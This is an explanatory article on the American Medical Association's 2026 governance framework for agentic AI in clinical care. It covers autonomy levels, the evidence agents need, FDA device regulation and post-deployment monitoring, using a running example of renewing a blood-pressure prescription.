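# The American Medical Association's governance framework for agentic AI in clinical care

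## What the AMA released in October 2026

In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organization of physicians in the United States, published "Governance framework for agentic AI assuming clinical functions." The framework covers AI agents that take over some of the clinical functions doctors and nurses perform now, meaning tasks in patient care such as diagnosing, ordering a test or renewing a prescription. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through other software, whereas a chatbot only returns text.

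The AMA published the framework as a page on its website, in the section that helps physicians run a practice. Coverage in the health-care trade press began on October 13 with Bruce (2026), *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*, in Becker's Hospital Review. Vaidya (2026), *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, summarized the framework's contents in Healthcare Dive on October 15, and Gleeson (2026), *American Medical Association rolls out governance framework for agentic AI solutions*, covered it in Fierce Healthcare on October 16.

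The AMA does not regulate software or hospitals, so the framework is not legally binding. Vaidya presents it as a guide to how the AMA itself will approach agents. At the end of the month, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) described the AMA's recent guidance as meant for organizations that use and govern clinical AI. Both descriptions can be right, since a hospital can work through the framework before it switches an agent on, and the AMA's lobbyists can argue for the same positions before Congress and the state legislatures.

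### Authority that an agent has to earn

Vaidya reports one central principle, that an agent needs supporting evidence before it performs clinical functions and must keep performing well afterward. Bruce's headline describes the agent as earning "clinical authority," which means permission to perform a clinical function without a clinician approving every step.

The word "earn" implies that an agent begins with no authority, and that whoever wants to use it must show that it deserves some. If a hospital instead installed the agent and removed it only after complaints, as is common with office software, the patients treated before the first complaint would be the ones harmed by its mistakes.

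The AMA's principle also calls for continued performance because agents and the conditions they work in change. A vendor may replace the underlying model, or a hospital may open a clinic whose patients are older and sicker than those in the original study. Either change can make an agent perform worse even if its settings stay the same, and under the principle, an agent that gets worse should lose some of the autonomy it had earned.

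Vaidya's summary includes no threshold for meeting the principle. Few people would argue that untested software should treat patients, so the principle is easy to agree with in this general form. People start to disagree over how much evidence is enough and who gets to judge it.

### What makes software an agent

Suppose a 60-year-old woman takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, and her prescription runs out next week. Her clinic may already use older kinds of AI in her care. A risk score uses her age, blood pressure and cholesterol to estimate her chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years, say 12%. A note-writing tool drafts a record of her appointment from the audio, which her doctor corrects and signs. Both tools produce only a number or text, and a person takes any action that follows.

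Now suppose the clinic gives an agent the goal of keeping her treatment up to date. The agent searches her record and finds no blood test in the past year, which matters because lisinopril can raise potassium and affect the kidneys. It orders the test. When the result comes back normal a few days later, the agent sends the renewal to her pharmacy and messages her that the drug is on its way. If her potassium had been high, it would have held the renewal and alerted a nurse.

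Roberts and Kowalczyk (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare*, describe this as a loop. The agent plans, acts, checks the result and adjusts, then repeats until it finishes the job, passes it to a person or stops. Both authors work for health-software companies, and they wrote this for the blog of the trade association for makers of electronic health records. They conclude that health care now has to govern the path an agent takes as well as the answer it reaches. The lisinopril case supports their conclusion. If the agent had read another patient's potassium result by mistake, it might have sent the same renewal, and a doctor who checked only the renewal would have found nothing wrong.

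*Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026), a short review of the research, gives nearly the same definition, in which an agent plans toward a goal, uses tools, and changes course based on intermediate results. Memory can help, but some agents work without it. Ardic also treats human oversight as a safeguard for clinical use, separate from the agent's own capabilities. Agents can complete multi-step tasks without human oversight, as Vaidya reports, but the people who set them up in a given hospital decide whether they do.

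They vary a good deal in how much they leave to the agent, and *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a five-level scale for this. The right-hand column below applies the levels to the woman on lisinopril.

| Level | Liu and Liu's name for it | What the software might do for her |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Shows her ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke |
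| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends that her doctor renew the drug |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares the renewal, which goes out only if her doctor approves it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Renews the drug itself while her test results stay within set limits |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Adjusts her drugs and doses over months as her readings change |

Liu and Liu mark two boundaries on the scale. At A2, the software starts to prepare actions that a computer can carry out, but a clinician must still knowingly authorize each one. Clinical authority, in the sense of the AMA's principle, begins at A3, where the clinician no longer authorizes each action.

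The program may be identical on either side of that step, except for whether a doctor has to click. Liu and Liu therefore assign a level to one task and one action in one workflow, rather than to a product. The clinic's agent could be at A3 for ordering blood tests and at A2 for renewing prescriptions, even for the same patient.

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a guide for people who run academic medical centers, lists several systems in daily use that already act with some independence. A tool from Epic, the electronic health record company, can search clinical data on its own and fill in sets of orders in advance. Other agents handle prior authorization, the approval an insurer requires before it will pay for certain treatments, and submit requests without anyone triggering them. Inbox tools sort patients' messages and draft replies, and in some configurations they send the replies too.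 On Liu and Liu's scale, orders that wait for a signature would be A2, but a reply sent to a patient without human review looks more like A3, even if the medical question is minor.

News coverage defines agentic AI more loosely. Vaidya lists ambient documentation, in which a tool listens to a visit and writes it up, as a use of agentic AI, along with diagnostics and patient monitoring. Under Roberts and Kowalczyk's test, a tool that only drafts a note is generative AI, not an agent. It becomes an agent when it also places the orders that the doctor mentioned aloud. Vendors add such features through software updates, so a hospital that bought a documentation tool may end up with an agent.

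### The four questions

The core of the framework is a set of four questions. Vaidya, who summarizes the questions without quoting them, says they cover which tasks AI tools should be allowed to perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for what the tools do. Bruce describes the four as guiding liability, which determines who pays when a patient is harmed, and licensure, the system by which states decide who may practice medicine.

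Permitted tasks have to be defined more narrowly than "managing blood pressure." For the woman on lisinopril, that includes ordering a blood test, reading the result, renewing the drug, changing the dose and telling her about it. A hospital would have to rule on each of these separately, since a wrong dose can do much more harm than an unnecessary blood test. The developer has to choose which of these tasks to build for and take responsibility for. Lawmakers have to decide whether to bar software from some tasks altogether.

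Whether a task is safe depends on the situation. Renewing lisinopril is routine for a stable 60-year-old patient, but it could be disastrous for a patient who has just become pregnant, because the drug can injure or kill a fetus. So a hospital that lets an agent renew prescriptions also has to define which patients it may do that for, what should make it stop, and who takes over when it does. Safety therefore depends partly on staffing, such as whether the clinic has adequate night cover when an agent hands a problem to a nurse at two in the morning. Developers have to state the conditions under which they tested the product, and a legislature might require a clinician to be available whenever an agent is working.

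Accountability is another problem. Suppose the agent renews the drug for the pregnant patient. Her doctor never saw the request, the hospital chose the settings, and the developer wrote the software that missed the pregnancy in her record. Each can blame the other two. A hospital and a developer can settle some of this beforehand in their contract, and lawmakers can settle more of it by statute. The AMA returned to the problem on October 29 with a separate framework on liability.

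An agent that performs clinical functions does work for which a human would need a license, so a state must either fit the agent into its licensing system or explain why the agent needs no license. The AMA has since taken a position on part of this question in a November 2026 policy, which the AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* summarizes in its subtitle as "Not AI."

These subjects depend on one another. If a developer tested its agent only on adults with stable blood pressure and a hospital uses it on all patients, the hospital has changed the situations in which the agent works and has probably taken on more of the blame if something goes wrong. Similarly, when a hospital decides which tasks an agent will do, it partly decides who is accountable, even if it leaves that question for its lawyers to settle later.

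The AMA published four questions instead of rules. The same questions can be applied to an agent that renews prescriptions and to one that watches heart monitors, and they will not go out of date with the next model. But they are not very demanding. Two hospitals could work through them in good faith, and one could allow an agent to change doses while the other forbids it to order a blood test. The questions alone would not show that either hospital was wrong. That would require an outside standard for good answers, and the principle about evidence is the closest thing to one in the published accounts.

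### Guidance, and not voted policy

The AMA, a voluntary association founded in 1847, issues documents through several bodies, and these documents differ in authority. Its official positions come from the House of Delegates, an elected assembly with seats for state medical societies and specialty societies. The House holds its annual meeting in June and an interim meeting in November. Between meetings, a Board of Trustees runs the association, with councils that study particular fields and a large professional staff.

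In October 2025, the AMA launched a staff unit for this subject, the Center for Digital Health and AI. According to JUCM, a journal for urgent-care clinicians, the AMA plans to use the Center to work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for AI that supports clinical decisions. The Center also publishes reports, including *AI and the Practice of Medicine*, which covers physicians' responsibility and accountability for patient care.

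Policy that requires a House vote takes longer. Typically a delegation submits a resolution, and the House adopts it, rejects it or refers it to the Board, which studies the matter and reports back for a vote. The Board can also start the process itself. According to an AMA Board report, the trustees approved a set of advocacy principles on AI in November 2023, which the Council on Legislation had drafted. The House had adopted its earlier AI policies in 2018 and 2019, before large language models were used in clinical care, and the Board judged that those policies no longer covered the field. The Board then based its report largely on the new principles.

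A vote by the delegates usually results in an instruction to the AMA itself, which binds its officers and lobbyists but not hospitals. The AMA's *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* describes one case, in which the delegates directed the association to recognize the need for clear disclosure to clinicians whenever AI plays a part in a patient's care. They also directed it to call on developers and hospitals to match their safeguards to the harm a system could do.

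The October framework is guidance. It came out in mid-October, four months after the House of Delegates' annual meeting and some weeks before its interim meeting. Vaidya reports the release but mentions no vote. The AMA also put the framework's page in the same section of its website as the Center's report on accountability, so the framework probably came from the Center. The AMA can therefore revise it without waiting for a meeting, and the delegates are not committed to it.

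The House had, however, passed a resolution at one of its annual meetings ordering the AMA to study the regulation and licensure of autonomous and semiautonomous AI "performing clinical functions," a phrase close to the framework's title. The resolution also requires the AMA to seek laws under which AI tools work within a physician-led team, at the treating physician's direction.

The framework may not agree with the policies that the AMA's House of Delegates adopted at its June 2026 meeting. According to the AMA, those policies treat AI as an assistive tool and rule it out as an autonomous decision-maker. The AMA also prefers to read "AI" as "augmented intelligence," which implies the same assistive role. An agent that earns clinical authority seems to go beyond that role.

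An agent at Liu and Liu's level A2 satisfies both, because a doctor approves every action. At A3, the doctor has set limits beforehand and may review a batch of renewals afterwards, but nobody approved this particular renewal for this woman. One can call that physician oversight, in the way that a standing order to nurses is a physician's order, or autonomous decision-making with a physician's name attached. If the House's position and the guidance ever directly conflict, the House's position would prevail because it is the official one.

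### Why the framework came when it did

AI use had spread quickly to most physicians. In the AMA's own surveys, 38% used it in 2023 and 66% in 2024, and JUCM puts the 2026 figure at 81%. The surveys count professional use of any kind, so they don't measure how common agents are. A doctor who has a chatbot summarize a journal article presumably counts the same as one whose clinic lets an agent renew prescriptions.

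Vaidya notes that industry groups have been issuing guidance on agents in the absence of federal regulation, and the series that Roberts and Kowalczyk opened on October 22 is another example. A Board report prepared for the 2024 annual meeting of the AMA's House of Delegates had already described national oversight of AI as lagging. At the time, the Board was worried about tools that wrote office notes and patient messages.

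An earlier AMA framework, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), is about the doctor and hardly mentions particular technologies. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reported on it on August 19 and described the debate over whether doctors would still be needed as heating up. The AMA developed the framework with the Digital Medicine Society, a nonprofit that works on digital health. The society's background study, *AMA DiMe Phase 1 Landscape Report*, was meant to give participants at a joint meeting a common set of facts before they tried to agree on what physicians are for.

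The August framework's answer is that a physician's tasks will change and five responsibilities will not:

1. Preserve trust through human connection, which includes helping patients make sense of what they have learned from AI before they arrive.
2. Exercise clinical judgment, by weighing competing risks against what a particular patient wants.
3. Lead changes in medical practice, including decisions about which work stays with physicians and which can pass to other staff, to patients or to technology.
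4. Oversee the responsible use of technology, and step in when it fails an individual patient.
5. Advance the profession, above all by training new doctors who have enough expertise of their own to supervise the machines.

The AMA concedes a good deal for a professional association. "The objective is not to preserve every task physicians perform today," it writes, which would allow an agent to renew prescriptions. But physicians would help decide which tasks to give up and where human oversight remains essential. The AMA supports this by appealing to the profession's history and values, and cites no studies in the framework. Readers may fairly consider that a physicians' organization wrote it. Medical Economics describes a companion roadmap that also covers other clinical professionals and patients, but in the framework physicians lead, while patients define what care is worth having.

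The document's subtitle, "An Enduring Scope of Practice," is an odd choice of words. Scope of practice is ordinarily a legal term for the clinical acts that state law allows a licensed professional to perform, and none of the five responsibilities is such an act. A state board could not use "preserve trust," for example, to decide whether an agent may order a potassium test.

The October framework comes closer to answering that sort of question, and it gives physicians a way to carry out the fourth responsibility in particular. There is also a difficulty that the August document does not discuss. Stepping in when technology fails a patient takes time, and Vaidya's main worry about agents is that a wrong or biased decision could do serious harm before any clinician can intervene.

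## The evidence an AI agent would need before treating patients

If an agent's mistake can reach a patient before a clinician has time to step in, most of the checking has to happen before the agent is allowed to act. The AMA's principle calls for evidence at that stage, but "evidence" could range from a good score on a licensing exam to a trial that follows 10,000 patients for two years.

The House of Delegates was a little more specific in June 2026. Henry reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that delegates told the AMA to seek laws requiring autonomous and semiautonomous tools to have "transparent, auditable data demonstrating safety and efficacy." "Auditable" implies that someone besides the vendor can check the figures. In medicine, "efficacy" usually means that a treatment works under controlled conditions, while "effectiveness" means that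 it works in ordinary practice, so the policy, read strictly, would accept a controlled test. An earlier set of AMA principles called for only "clinically validated" products to reach the market, which sounds closer to ordinary practice but also doesn't specify a type of study.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices and some software, has gone into more detail. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, sets no requirements but describes a possible sequence of tests. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), the agency based the sequence on medical training, in which doctors pass exams, work under supervision and undergo periodic reevaluation. An agent could go through much the same stages.

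### Past and simulated cases

The cheapest test uses cases with known answers. The developer of the prescription agent could give it 3,000 old records of patients on lisinopril and compare its decisions with those of an expert panel. This test can't hurt anyone, and the developer can add rare problems, such as an unexpected pregnancy, and reuse the cases to test the next version.

The FDA calls this benchmarking. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) lists the abilities such an exam would cover: clinical knowledge, analysis, safety behavior, communication, and performance across different patient groups. For agents, the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds the ability to plan and carry out multi-step tasks safely. Developers would also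 have to set the scoring rules and pass mark before testing, as Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains. Otherwise, a developer could see the results and then set the pass mark just below them.

Language models now do very well on tests of this type. In April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center published experiments in *Science*, some using the records of real patients whom the emergency department had already treated. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors at diagnosing patients and deciding what to do next. In one case, the model correctly flagged lupus as a possible cause of a patient's heart inflammation, based on the record.

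The most striking results come from Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which runs a language model as a virtual panel of physicians who take different approaches to the same case. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* reports that the first version correctly diagnosed 85.5% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 20% for 21 experienced physicians. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that the physicians had to work without textbooks and other resources they would normally use, so the test understated their ability.

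A second study, which Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, partly answers that objection. Generalist physicians and MAI-DxO again worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests, but this time the physicians had reference materials. Microsoft AI (October 2026), in *Building Medical Superintelligence*, reports these results:

| Type of simulated case | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
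|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians did better than those in the earlier study, but they were different people, so the reference materials may not explain all of the improvement. Microsoft's system still led by a wide margin, though its lead shrank from 47 percentage points on the very hard cases to 33 on the more typical ones, which are closer to what an emergency doctor sees on an ordinary shift. The system was right in four out of five of these typical cases, while the physicians were right in fewer than half.

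That is strong evidence that the software can diagnose from a well-documented case. A written case includes the facts needed to solve it. Treating a patient is different, first because her own account and her record may omit those facts or get them wrong. The woman on lisinopril may not mention that she has started taking ibuprofen every day for her knee, which can harm the kidneys when combined with lisinopril, and her record may still show a dose that another clinic changed last year.

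Published cases also end in a diagnosis, whereas many people who come in with headaches or tiredness have no serious disease. A system tested only on sick patients could score well and then send healthy people for scans. Medical Economics made this point about the 2025 study, which left out the routine and ambiguous cases that make up much of primary care.

Simulated patients also can't be harmed. A system that orders a biopsy and reaches the right diagnosis scores a point, even though the biopsy might have caused a real patient to bleed. Microsoft counted the cost of tests, but that captures only some of the risk to patients. The score also measures correct diagnoses rather than recovery, and a better diagnosis doesn't always change the treatment.

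Diagnostic scores also don't measure how well an agent does its other jobs. For example, an agent can correctly decide to renew a lisinopril prescription but send the renewal to the wrong pharmacy.

### Running silently beside clinicians

The next step is to connect the agent to a working clinic without letting it act on its decisions. It reads live records and keeps a log of what it would have done, while the clinicians treat patients as usual without seeing the log. The FDA calls this shadow deployment. Afterward, reviewers compare the agent's decisions with the clinicians' and judge who was right where they differ, since the clinician may have been wrong.

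Silent running shows whether the agent works with one hospital's records and patients. This is worth testing separately because the Digital Medicine Society found that AI's specialist-level results on defined tasks do not consistently hold up in real-world use. According to *Clinical Domain*, a guide for leaders of academic medical centers, hospitals commonly rely on a vendor's accuracy figures and then learn from patient outcomes that the figures do not hold locally.

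The same guide gives a better example. Before deploying a platform that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, Cleveland Clinic validated it on its own patients, and the clinic kept monitoring it afterward. Across more than 760,000 patient encounters, the platform found 46% more sepsis cases than the older tools and produced a tenth as many false alerts. These figures measure alerts, and learning whether fewer patients died would take another study.

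Silent testing works better for a sepsis alert than for an agent. An alert is a single output that reviewers can check against what happened to the patient. An agent's second step depends on the result of its first, which a silent test may not produce, so the longer the task, the less of it the test can evaluate. For example, if the agent would have ordered a potassium test but the doctor didn't, no result comes back, and reviewers can't learn whether the agent would have read it correctly, held the renewal or alerted the nurse.

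A clinic can fill some of that gap by running the agent at level A2 on the scale from Liu and Liu, where the agent prepares each action and a clinician approves it. The test is then actually done, and a real result comes back. But the clinician may catch the agent's errors before they do harm. This protects patients but makes it harder to tell how the agent would perform alone, so the clinic needs to record every correction as well as the final outcome.

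### Trials that follow patients

Only a prospective study, which sets its measurements in advance and then follows patients, can show whether people are better off. The most convincing studies assign patients or clinics at random. For the prescription agent, researchers might choose 40 clinics, switch it on in 20 of them at random, and a year later compare the two groups' blood pressure, days without their drug, and hospital admissions for high potassium. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the clinics with the agent had healthier patients to start with. Such a trial also picks up side effects that no test of the software could, such as nurses answering the phone late because they are busy with the agent's alerts.

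Trials are slow and expensive because serious harm is fairly rare. Suppose 1% of patients would normally be hospitalized for a medication problem in a year, and the agent cuts that to 0.5%. Researchers would need about 4,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if they assigned whole clinics rather than individual patients to each group.

One large prospective study of a language model in working clinics comes from Penda Health, a primary care chain in Nairobi, Kenya. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness, Adan and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that Penda built on an OpenAI model and evaluated with OpenAI. The tool reviewed clinicians' decisions during the visit and warned them of possible errors. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the tool and others did not. Independent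 physicians who rated a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it.

The Kenyan study is a much better guide to practice than a simulated case because the tool helped busy clinicians treating real patients. But the researchers did not find a statistically significant difference in how many patients later said they were not feeling better. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so even a large drop in errors may lead to only a small change in health, or none that a study can detect. The tool also only advised clinicians. Its results support using a language model at level A1, where a clinician can ignore it, but provide little evidence about an agent that treats patients alone.

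Epocrates, a clinical reference service for doctors, summarizes the April *Science* study in *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). It, too, recommends treating such models as an addition to the doctor's judgment until prospective studies validate them. Henry reports that the AMA's Council on Science and Public Health considers AI's long-term effect on patient outcomes undetermined.

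### What 250 clean cases can prove

Utah's prescription-renewal program required doctors to check an agent's first 250 renewals in each class of drugs. Finding no harmful error in those 250 would prove less about the agent's safety than one might expect.

Let *p* be the agent's true rate of harmful errors. The chance that it gets one case right is 1 − *p*, so the chance that it gets *n* independent cases right in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent with a fairly high error rate can still have a lucky run. The usual convention is to rule out a value of *p* if it would produce a run this good less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives, for small *p*, a limit of about 3/*n*. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.)

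For 250 cases the limit is 3/250, or 1.2%. An agent that harms one patient in 200 would pass this test 29% of the time. The table shows the limit for longer runs, and how many harmful errors would still be possible if the agent then renewed 100,000 prescriptions.

| Cases with no harmful error | Error rates ruled out, with 95% confidence | Errors still possible in 100,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
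| 250 | Above 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | Above 0.3% | 300 |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | Above 0.01% | 10 |

It takes about 3,000 cases without an error to show that an agent harms fewer than one patient in 1,000. If one error occurs, it takes about 4,700.

These are best-case figures because they assume that reviewers notice every harmful error. If reviewers notice only half, the limit doubles, and 250 clean cases rule out only rates above 2.4%. The cases also have to be independent. Two hundred and fifty renewals for similar patients at one clinic repeatedly test the agent on much the same problem, and may not include the kind of record that causes it to make errors.

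An average error rate can also hide a higher rate among the patients at most risk. If five of the 250 patients were pregnant and the agent handled all five correctly, its error rate in pregnancy could still be as high as 45%. A small clinic would need years to see enough pregnant patients. Simulated cases are most useful here because a developer can include 3,000 pregnant patients in the test.

To judge whether an agent's error rate is low enough, the FDA suggests comparing the agent with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice," according to Digital Health Insights. If doctors make a harmful error in one renewal out of 500, an agent would need to complete about 1,500 renewals with no harmful errors to show that it is no worse. Few clinics know their doctors' error rate, so most would have to measure that too. The FDA has not settled on numbers, and Lenz notes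 that it asked the public what sample sizes and outcomes such studies should use.

### Why the evidence expires

A clean record applies only to one version of the software. The April 2026 *Science* study tested OpenAI's o1, which was first released in 2024, and OpenAI had released several newer models by the time the study appeared. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool today will probably get a model that no published study has tested.

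Newer models are usually better on average, but they can still do more harm if their errors affect different patients. For example, suppose the old version of the prescription agent makes ten errors in 10,000 cases, all in patients with kidney disease, and the clinic's nurses have learned to check those patients by hand. If the new version makes only five errors, but all in patients who take a certain antidepressant, it might do more harm because the nurses are still checking the patients with kidney disease instead.

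Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026) raises a similar worry about agents that refine their own methods as they work. In it, health-care lawyer James Hennessy points out that an agent the FDA approves in January might work quite differently by July. Users can learn where a fixed program tends to fail, but an agent that keeps changing can start to fail in new ways without anybody noticing.

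The patients change as well. Suppose an agent's error rate is 0.1% in most patients and 2% in those with kidney disease, who make up 5% of a clinic's patients. Its overall rate is about 0.2%. If the clinic then takes over a kidney practice and their share rises to 30%, the overall rate more than triples, to about 0.7%, even though the software hasn't changed.

The FDA's paper suggests several ways to monitor software after release, each of which catches different problems. Rerunning the original test cases will show if an update has made the agent worse, but it will miss a change in patients because the cases still describe the old ones. Software can also monitor incoming data for changes, such as a jump in the average age, which gives an early warning but doesn't show whether errors have increased. Clinicians can review a random sample of the agent's decisions, which covers changes in both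 the software and the patients, but slowly, since 3,000 cases take more than a year at 50 reviews a week.

Basile Njei, a physician at Yale, suggested to Managed Healthcare Executive that independent "verifier agents" could do some of this checking continuously. They would be faster than people, but someone would have to test them too. A verifier that uses the same model as the agent could easily make the same mistakes.

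The AMA already has a schedule for retesting AI, but adopted it for the tools that health insurers use in clinical review. Henry reports that delegates want a full audit of these tools at least once a year, and a new audit whenever the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines change materially. The same schedule would make just as much sense for an agent that prescribes drugs, where an undetected change can hurt someone sooner.

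An audit also needs consequences. Liu and Liu propose an "autonomy safety case", a written argument that links an agent's authority to evidence from the place where it works and records the remaining risks. When the conditions behind the argument fail, the hospital withholds the action, moves it to a lower level or suspends it. Under such a rule, the clinic could return its agent to A2 after every major update, with a doctor approving each renewal, until the new version had built up its own clean record. Liu and Liu say that others still need to test whether the proposal is workable and how burdensome it would be.

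### Which software the FDA regulates

The FDA can require evidence only for products that count as medical devices. Federal law defines a device largely by its intended use, so software is generally a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts several kinds of software, including scheduling and billing software and most electronic health records.

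The exception that matters most here is for clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a clinician decide. To qualify, it must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as a CT scan or a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, and not to a patient.
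- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA updated its guidance on this exception in January 2026. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency considers whether the software supports a professional's judgment or replaces and directs it, and whether the professional can check its reasoning. The FDA also no longer intends to enforce device rules against tools that offer a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tools meet the other conditions.

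A tool at level A1 that recommends renewing lisinopril, and shows the doctor the normal potassium result and the guideline behind the advice, probably qualifies for the exemption. The agent at A3 does not qualify, because it sends the renewal itself before any professional reviews the basis for it. The exemption therefore ends at roughly the point where clinical authority, as the AMA uses the term, begins.

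The FDA does not currently review every agent beyond that point. According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency says some agentic systems may not be devices, but the FDA's discussion paper does not explain how to tell which ones are. After the paper came out, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market was using generative AI in a regulated way. The agents hospitals already use have therefore not had this kind of review.

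A product may go through the FDA without having been tested on patients in a trial. Most moderate-risk devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This is a reasonable way to regulate a new thermometer, but a poor substitute for the evidence that the AMA's principle seems to call for. A hospital should not treat FDA clearance as proof that an agent improves patients' health.

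### Approving changes in advance

Regulators developed device rules for products that stay the same after they leave the factory. If a manufacturer makes a significant change, it normally has to go back to the FDA, and a company that updates its software every few weeks can't do that each time.

The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan. In its original application, the manufacturer describes each change it expects to make, how it will test it, and what risks it could bring. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Covington dates the first such plans to 2020, several years before Congress gave the agency explicit authority for them.

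The prescription agent's developer might use a plan to retrain the agent every quarter on newer records, releasing each version only if it passes the same 3,000 test cases. The plan could not cover letting the agent start adjusting doses, because that would be a new use with new risks.

Generative AI complicates this arrangement because the manufacturer often does not control the main component. Many products run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company supplies and updates. The FDA holds the device's manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished product, but the manufacturer may learn little about what its supplier changed. The agency has asked whether contracts or technical controls could help. It has also suggested that model suppliers could voluntarily file confidential information with the FDA for manufacturers to cite in their applications.

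### What the AMA asked of the FDA

The FDA took comments on its discussion paper until October 19, 2026. That month the AMA called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation in devices (*AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine*). This follows from its existing policy H-480.939, on augmented intelligence in health care, which holds that regulation should reflect a system's risk of harm and its benefits.

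The FDA is considering a similar approach. Its paper rates software by how independently it acts, from giving information to acting without supervision, and by how much harm a wrong output could do. By that measure, an agent that reminds the woman to have a blood test would need little evidence, while one that changes her dose on its own would need a lot. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that software for patients may need tighter controls than software for clinicians, since patients are less able to recognize a mistake.

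The AMA and the FDA agree on the principle, but Covington points out that the FDA does not say how much testing it would expect at each level of risk. Someone still has to make the hard decisions, such as whether a dose change needs a randomized trial and whether a renewal needs only a month of silent running. Covington expects formal policy to take several months or years.

The AMA and the FDA may also conflict over timing. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterward. An agent with clinical authority would then receive some of that authority before earning it, and patients would bear the risk in the meantime. The AMA could accept this if the agent began with easy cases and needed a doctor's approval. It would be harder to reconcile with the AMA's principle if the agent acted alone from the first day. Lenz,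 who advises companies on device regulation, doubts that much will change, because the FDA has suggested the same exchange for other devices and been reluctant to follow through.

### The cost of waiting

The main objection to all this testing is that delay hurts patients too. Advisory Board (2026) describes an article in the medical journal *JAMA* that argues autonomous AI may soon outperform physicians, even those working with AI, and that keeping a human in the loop can make results worse. If this is right, doctors will make avoidable mistakes during every month that a good agent spends in testing. The MAI-DxO results make the argument more plausible than it was two years ago.

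The pace of development strengthens the objection. A two-year trial will probably report on a model that nobody uses any more, and the hospital will then be told it needs another trial for the new one. Small hospitals also lack the money for testing. 24x7, a trade magazine about medical equipment, reports that the American Hospital Association urged the FDA to focus monitoring on higher-risk devices and to address infrastructure and resource barriers.

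Nobody knows which agents are good until someone has tested them. A system that beats doctors on simulated cases may well beat them in a clinic, but the sepsis tools that *Clinical Domain* describes show how often performance can depend on local conditions. The Penda study also shows that fewer errors may not measurably improve health. An untested agent can also repeat one mistake across thousands of patients in a day, which no single doctor could do.

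Testing doesn't have to take years, either. A health system that renews 100 lisinopril prescriptions a day would collect 3,000 silent cases in a month. Patients could benefit even sooner if the agent prepared renewals for a doctor to approve, since it would do most of the renewal work while the evidence accumulated. Hall Render notes that the FDA does not suggest a prospective trial for every device. Liu and Liu go further and treat greater autonomy as optional, so some tasks could stay at A1 or A2 permanently.

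For a renewal at a well-staffed clinic, the reply seems right. The patient gets her drug either way, so a month of silent running does her no harm. The case for a proper trial is even stronger for an agent that changes doses. The objection is strongest where there is no doctor to compare the agent with. If a rural clinic has lost its only physician, patients there may run out of lisinopril, and their blood pressure will rise before the agent has completed the required 3,000 clean cases.

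## Which clinical tasks an agent may perform, and under whose supervision

A rural clinic that has lost its only doctor might reasonably let an agent renew lisinopril prescriptions but not change the dose, even if the same software could do both. A mistaken renewal usually keeps a patient on a drug she already tolerates, whereas a mistaken dose change gives her a dose that is new to her, and with no doctor in the building, the error could go unnoticed for weeks.

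### Sorting tasks before an agent gets them

A hospital can sort tasks by how badly an error would hurt the patient, whether it could be undone, and how soon a clinician would notice. An unnecessary potassium test for a patient on lisinopril does no harm beyond a needle stick and the expense. Renewing lisinopril for a patient who has just become pregnant can permanently injure the fetus. How soon someone notices depends partly on the supply, since a patient with 30 pills will need to contact somebody within a month, while one with 90 can go three months.

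An agent's omissions are harder to notice than its wrong actions. If it orders the wrong test, someone sees a puzzling result and asks about it. If it fails to order a test, there is no result to question, and a patient's potassium could rise for a year before anyone notices.

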